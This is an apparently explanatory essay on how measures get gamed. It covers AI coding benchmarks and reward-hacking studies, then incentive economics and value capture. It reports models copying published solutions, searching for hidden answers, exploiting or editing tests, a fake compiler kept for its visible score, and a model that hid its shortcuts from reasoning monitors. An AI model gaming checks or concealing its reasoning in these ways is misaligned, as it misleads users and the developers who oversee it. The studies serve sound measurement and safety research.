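The 66% includes 247 tasks where the problem was in the grading program or the computing environment, and 21 without a confirmed defect. Without these, the figure is 29%, close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams may not have found fault with the same tasks.

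Dan and colleagues also separate faults that could make correct work fail from faults that made a task too easy or could let incomplete work pass. The main fault was of the first kind in 403 of their 480 tasks and of the second kind in 56. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test required a name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions did not say so. No system had passed this task in the earlier runs. Once the instructions mentioned the ending, all five systems they tried passed.

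On that count alone, the original scores look too low. But one leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those after the researchers blocked access. Dan and colleagues cite another team's repair effort that also blocked leaks, after which 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

The repaired version has 642 tasks. To check a change to the instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone. Under rules that block outside help, Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the tasks (99.4%). Faults in the benchmark probably caused most of the strongest systems' earlier failures. However, the original repairs were public before developers trained these systems, and the new rules cannot remove what a system memorised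 in training. Scores this close to 100% also make it hard to tell the best systems apart. A subset of 51 harder tasks separates the weaker systems, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%, but not the top four.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

A programmer who uses an AI system for a large project often cannot read all the code and relies on automated tests instead. The system usually sees those tests and keeps revising its code until it passes them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far this process misleads the programmer.

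Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small program of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which check one feature at a time. A held-out set, which the system never sees, checks whether the features work together. It adds no requirements beyond the specification, and for every task a reference program passes both sets. The gap is

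$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

In one task the system had to build a database. Visible tests checked separately whether the database could combine two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all three in one request. One program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its code handled each feature separately, so the part that grouped rows could not use the columns that another part had brought in. Zhao and colleagues do not think this was deliberate.

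They nevertheless call the gap a measure of reward hacking, meaning gaming by an AI system. That name is too strong, because an imperfect program can have a gap without any gaming. If each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a program will pass 90% of the single-feature tests but only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the tests that combine three features, which is a gap of 17 points. This effect cannot explain the database result, where the visible score was perfect, but it makes small gaps hard to interpret.

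Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and held-out tests. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests, so those scores could not distinguish them, but the weaker models passed far fewer held-out tests. Larger projects tended to have larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

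Deliberate exploits were rare, but one shows what can happen when developers select by score on the visible tests. One run produced a real compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version from the same run was a fake that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, but the selection procedure kept it over the real compiler.

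Showing the system more demanding tests did not reliably narrow the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the database gap from 35 points to 9 (these figures come from a separate comparison), but increased the compiler gap by 25 points. Even a small gap does not guarantee that the system will work for users, since the held-out tests are also a finite sample of what users might do.

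### Rates from 0% to nearly every model

Other researchers look for exploits in the record of what a system did. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. Thaman then used fixed rules to search the record of commands and files for six kinds of exploit. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but different later training.

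In November 2026, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reported that nearly every model tested had looked for an existing answer to a task. Gui ran each of eight models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects. The environment contained no answers, so the study counts attempts to find them, whether or not those attempts could have succeeded. There were 18 tasks on which at least one model made an attempt. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline. It showed only one suspicious pattern, on one task, and Gui considers that pattern ordinary engineering.

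| | SpecBench | Reward Hacking Benchmark | *Coding or Cheating?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Visible score minus held-out score | An exploit in the record, even if the final answer is right | An attempt to find the answer, even if it fails |
| Opportunity | Visible tests that cover features separately | Shortcuts available alongside honest solutions | No answers available, tasks chosen for difficulty |
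| Amount of evidence | 30 tasks, about 2,000 runs in total | 40 task instances per model, plus 35 linked chains | 20 tasks, three runs per model on each |
| Main result | Smaller gaps in stronger models | 0% to 13.9% of observations | Attempts on 18 of 20 tasks |

The same run could count in one of these studies but not in the others. The database program has a large gap but involved no exploit. A system that takes a forbidden shortcut and still produces a correct program counts in Thaman's study but may have no gap. An unsuccessful search for the answer counts in Gui's study, even if it changes no score.

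This also explains why greater ability seems to help in one study and not in another. A system can have a large gap because it cannot make a complicated program work, and greater ability helps with that, but whether it takes a shortcut also depends on other things. In Thaman's tests, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of tasks (87.9% and 88.5%), but their exploit rates were 11.8% and 0%.

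OpenAI treats recalling a repair from training as contamination because it makes the score a worse guide to ability, while Gui counts it as honest because the system did nothing improper during the run. Gui's rules flag some file searches that could have an innocent purpose, so a stricter rule would flag fewer cases.

"Nearly every model" includes any model that made at least one attempt, so the count grows with the number of runs. In Gui's study, eight models ran each task three times, for 24 runs per task. If every run had the same independent 9% chance of an attempt, about 90% of the tasks would have at least one. The real rate was probably higher, since several models made attempts on many of the tasks, but the published tables do not show how many of each model's three runs contained one. The result also covers a limited group of developers, as Gui left out the GPT models because they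 did not fit the test software.

When Thaman made the honest solution harder without adding shortcuts, the measured rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude increases are too small to be reliable individually. Making the environment more secure lowered the average rate across models from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed task success, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%. The rates therefore depend on the environment and the difficulty of the tasks as well as on the model.

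### What a usable report states

Ulurmak and Kurban say that a defensible report of an exploit rate should state the unit counted, such as a run, a step or a model, and describe the system's opportunity to exploit, including whether it could inspect the tests or the scoring program. The report should also give the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. They also ask whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole, and warn against combining different kinds of exploit into one rate.

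These details affect how to interpret the 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is per separately scored step, and 40 task instances with six steps each give about 240 steps. From these, Thaman puts the upper limit on the true rate at 1.3%, so the result does not show that the model never exploits a test. The environment had ordinary security, and the tasks were of standard difficulty. An automatic search of the record identified exploits. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs from across the benchmark by hand, the search had been right about 47. It had missed nothing in 50 unflagged runs, but it could still miss a kind of exploit that its rules do not describe.

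## What a second measure cannot settle

Hidden tests, blood results and NAEP scores are useful checks because nobody gains much by raising them, but that can change. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes Britain's Year 1 phonics check, a test for five- and six-year-olds that researchers had found useful for spotting those at risk of reading difficulties. Officials soon used it to grade teachers and schools, which gave teachers a reason to drill children for it. Limits can become targets too. After regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines scheduled crews as close to the cap as they could.

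Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the model took 36.4% of its shortcuts silently, up from 11.2%. A developer who watched only the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

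### Adding a dial to the dashboard

O'Neil prefers a dashboard of many measures to a single number. Whether another measure helps depends on what people can do to change it. Suppose a lecturer teaches and does research. As in Budde's model, a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the university, and effort $a$ on a task costs the lecturer $a^2/2$. If the university pays only for research, at a rate of 1, the lecturer does one unit of research and no teaching. The surplus is 1/2, whereas one unit of each would produce a surplus of 1.

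Now the university adds student ratings and pays $s$ for each point. A unit of teaching raises the rating by one point. The lecturer can also raise it by marking generously, which is worth nothing to the university and adds $g$ points per unit of effort. The lecturer therefore puts $s$ units into teaching and $gs$ into generous marking, and the surplus is

$$\tfrac12 + s - \tfrac12 s^2(1+g^2).$$

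| Rating points per unit of generous marking ($g$) | Best pay per rating point | Surplus at that rate | Surplus if the university pays 1 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

If generous marking has no effect on ratings, the new measure removes the incentive to neglect teaching, and the two measures together have a congruity of 1. With $g = 1$ and full pay, the lecturer teaches as much as the university wants, but the effort wasted on marking cancels the gain. With $g = 2$, a university that trusts the ratings fully would do better without them. A small weight still helps, but the university must know $g$ to choose it. If each unit of generous marking also did harm worth $h$, for example by devaluing degrees, no weight on the ratings would help once $gh$ reached 1.

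The university could repair the scheme by counting the high marks each lecturer awards and deducting enough pay for each one to make generous marking pointless. As Thiele (2007) notes in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, an employer with enough suitable measures can remove the distortion of effort altogether. Suitable measures are hard to find, because each new one must respond to people's actions differently from the old ones. Manheim points out that testing more subjects does nothing about cheating if pupils can cheat on all the tests, and takes more time away from lessons.

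The example also assumes that teaching takes no time from research. At the University of Rochester's business school, which Thiele cites, teaching became much better and research declined after the school changed how it evaluated and rewarded its staff in the early 1990s. To say whether the school gained, someone has to decide how much research a given improvement in teaching is worth, which measurement alone cannot determine.

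### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Even if every task has an accurate measure, people may do only the one they find easiest. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employer who needs two tasks done and a worker who finds one of them harder. A unit of effort on the harder task is as tiring as $\lambda$ units on the easier one, with $\lambda$ above 1, and only the worker knows which task is harder.

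If both tasks pay the same, the worker does only the easier one. An employer who knew which task was harder could pay $\lambda$ times as much for it. But if the employer offers a choice of contracts, workers are tempted to choose the one that overpays for the task they find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts with fixed rates can get both kinds of worker to do some of each task.

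Their solution is to keep the worker uncertain about which task will earn more. In the simplest version, a coin toss picks one task, for which the employer pays $\beta$ per unit, and the other earns nothing. The worker knows about the coin but not how it will land. A worker who dislikes risk will put some effort into the harder task as insurance, because an extra pound is worth more when pay is low. At the best balance, an extra pound is worth $\lambda$ times as much if the coin picks the harder task as it is if the coin picks the easier one. With the utility function in the model, where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, this means

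$$\exp\big(r\beta(e_1 - e_2)\big) = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_1 - e_2 = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta},$$

where $e_1$ is effort on the easier task and $e_2$ effort on the harder one. The table uses $\lambda = 1.2$ and an effort cost of $\frac12(e_1 + 1.2e_2)^2$.

| Pay scheme | Aversion to risk ($r$) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 per unit for both tasks | any | 11.0 | 0 |
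| 22 per unit for the task the coin picks | 0.001 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| 22 per unit for the task the coin picks | 0.005 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 22 per unit for the task the coin picks | 0.02 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The average pay per unit is the same in every row, but with $r = 0.005$ the worker earns about 120 if the coin picks the easier task and 83 if it picks the harder one. Paying double on one measure also doubles the variance that measurement errors add to pay, compared with paying the single rate on both, if the errors in the two measures are independent and equally large. The employer has to compensate the worker for all this risk.

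Opacity is therefore not always worth its drawbacks. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract does better than an opaque one if the employer already knows which task is harder, if balanced effort isn't valuable enough, or if the worker hardly minds risk. In the example, a worker with $r$ below about 0.0008 would ignore the harder task and take the gamble. The coin toss does best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when measurement errors are small and the worker strongly dislikes risk.

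The coin is compared only with contracts that pay a fixed rate for each unit. A more complicated published contract could create the same incentives for less money, because the worker would bear less risk. But it would be hard to describe and understand, so part of the coin's advantage is its simplicity. The coin also doesn't help with a task that neither measure covers, or prevent a trick that raises both.

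### Secrecy and the right to know the rules

According to Ederer and colleagues, some American law schools exploited the published formula behind the *U.S. News* ranking. They cut their number of full-time students to raise the median test score of those they admitted, and created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures. *U.S. News* responded that it would move away from being "totally transparent" about its methods.

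Manheim considers three ways to withhold information that people could exploit. An organisation can keep the metric secret, which works best if people understand the goal and the metric is used only once, like a new exam paper each year. If the metric is reused, people will work out from the rewards what it measures, and managers who benefit from good results may leak it. The organisation can also choose the metric, or the weights on several metrics, after the work is done, so that evaluators can discard any that people have gamed. This delays feedback and lets evaluators favour their friends. The third way, randomisation, limits that favouritism, but it can reward unimportant things and seem unfair.

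All three seem to conflict with O'Neil's view that people have a right to know how they are judged. Secrecy conflicts with it most, because someone scored by a secret formula cannot point out that it uses the wrong facts, and outsiders cannot tell whether it works. A lottery need not hide the rule, since an organisation could publish every measure, every possible set of weights and the odds of each, and then draw the weights in public at the end of the year. Manheim suggests something close to this, with the method of randomisation fixed in advance.

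Even so, the draw could give different rewards to two people with equally good records. That may be acceptable for a hospital's annual bonus, but it would be hard to defend for a prison sentence or a mortgage. O'Neil's own answer, a formula that people cannot game even if they know it, would avoid this unfairness wherever someone could write one.

### Distortion or a difference in subject

Two measures may also disagree because they measure different things. Construct validity is the question of whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it, so a score can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. In the earlier example where teachers replaced geometry lessons with algebra, scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations on the algebra-only state test and by 0.1 on the broader audit test. The difference of 0.3 is distortion if people conclude that pupils are better at mathematics,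 but not if they conclude only that pupils are better at algebra.

Manheim argues that a valid measure must have a causal relationship with the goal. The direction of causation matters. A thermometer is a valid measure of fever because fever raises the reading, but cooling the thermometer does not cure the patient. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, so starts giving marks for questions. Pupils may then ask pointless questions that interrupt the lesson.

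An investigator who finds a gap between two tests can look for evidence that would differ between the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the tests measure different things | If pressure has distorted one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from before the rewards began | The gap already exists | The gap appears or grows after the rewards begin |
| Unfamiliar questions on topics that both tests cover | Pupils do as well as their scores suggest | Pupils do worse than their scores suggest |
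| Scores after the rewards end, with the same lessons | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |
| A later outcome that depends on the rewarded skill | It improves in line with the scores | It improves less than the scores do |

None of these kinds of evidence is decisive alone. Officials often introduce rewards and a new curriculum together, so a gap that appears then has two possible causes. Coached pupils may keep using their tricks for a while after the rewards end. Later outcomes take years to observe and depend on many other things. The evidence is stronger when several kinds agree, as with the Medicare patients whose recorded illness rose while their use of care and prescription drugs did not.

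*EvilGenie* (2025) tested AI systems that write programs on tasks that made cheating easy, for example by editing the files that contained the tests. It measured cheating with hidden tests, with a language model as judge, and by detecting changes to the test files, then compared the three measures with one another and with human review. The language model was very good at finding unambiguous cheating, and the hidden tests added little. One likely reason is that an honest program with a bug can also fail hidden tests, so they measure something slightly different from cheating.

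The unambiguous cases are the ones where people agree on what counts as cheating. A better detector cannot settle their disagreements about the other cases. Agreement between measures also does not prove much if they share a fault. For example, a gold reward and its proxy may both overrate confident answers.

### Adopting the metric as a goal

So far the target quantity has stayed the same while people optimised the proxy, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a case where the target changes too. In what he calls value capture, people adopt a simplified metric in place of their own richer values. Someone who buys a step counter to become healthier may end up caring mainly about the number of steps. Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the values it replaces. Manheim mentions a similar habit among managers, who forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal.

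In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but does not think simplification alone explains it. A proxy leaves things out by definition, but it may still be the best guide when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse by the standard of the original values.

Suppose, as in Neth's example, that a good life contains happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, that its value is $x + y$, and that limited resources require

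$$2^x + 2^y \le 20,$$

with neither quantity below zero. The best life has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A person who measures and maximises only happiness will keep moving resources out of beauty as long as any are left there, and will finish with $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. From a start of 3 each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. From a start of 2 each, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so even a crude proxy can improve on a poor starting point.

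Neth builds on a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If resources are limited and more of what a proxy counts always raises the proxy, maximising it eventually drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth adds that this leaves the person worse off than at the start if some omitted feature matters so much that any life with the minimum of it is worse than the present one. Neth thinks this is often true and concludes that Nguyen is largely right about value capture. But the result concerns the end of the process and does not establish how soon the damage begins, and a person who pursues the metric only moderately may never reach that end.

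The proof also keeps the true values fixed, whereas value capture changes them. If the walker now really cares only about steps, Neth's argument shows a loss by her earlier values but not by her present ones. Sometimes the new values are better, as when a person takes up running to lose weight and comes to love racing. One could ask people what they value, once before they start using a metric and again some time after they stop. If they returned to their old values and regretted the time spent on the metric, that would support Nguyen's diagnosis. If they still endorsed the new values, it would be odd to call the change a distortion.

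### When nobody agrees on the target

Measuring distortion as the proxy's gain minus the target's gain requires a number for the target. Neth's argument requires only a ranking, because maximising a proxy has made things worse if the outcome ranks below the starting point. People with different values may all agree on that ranking, and can then agree that a proxy has failed even though they have no common measure of success.

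They can sometimes agree on a minimum size too. Suppose that a school's reading score rises by 10 points. Careful checks show that reading has really improved by 6 points and art has got worse by 4, on a comparable scale. A parent who gives reading a weight of $w$ and art a weight of $1 - w$ would calculate

$$\Delta T = 6w - 4(1-w) = 10w - 4, \qquad \text{distortion} = 14 - 10w.$$

The distortion is 4 for a parent who cares only about reading and 9 for one who cares equally about both. Parents with $w$ below 0.4 will think the school has got worse, while the others will think it has improved. But every parent should accept that the score overstates the improvement by at least 4 points. An investigator can report that minimum along with the distortion for each set of weights, since reporting a single figure would hide the choice of weights.

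The calculation still assumes that parents disagree only about weights. Manheim lists life satisfaction, fitness for work, curiosity and informed citizenship among the aims of education, and notes that these aims often conflict and take decades to observe. Discussion may produce a compromise everyone can accept. If it doesn't, a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric, in Manheim's view.

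Arguments about machine intelligence raise the same problem. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence, sceptics often say the test did not measure what they meant, and their critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth defends the sceptics, arguing that if a system without general intelligence can pass a test, the test is faulty. This is reasonable if the sceptics can say what the test left out and what result would change their minds. Otherwise they could reject any test after seeing the score, and the gap they claim between the score and "real" intelligence could not count as a measurement.
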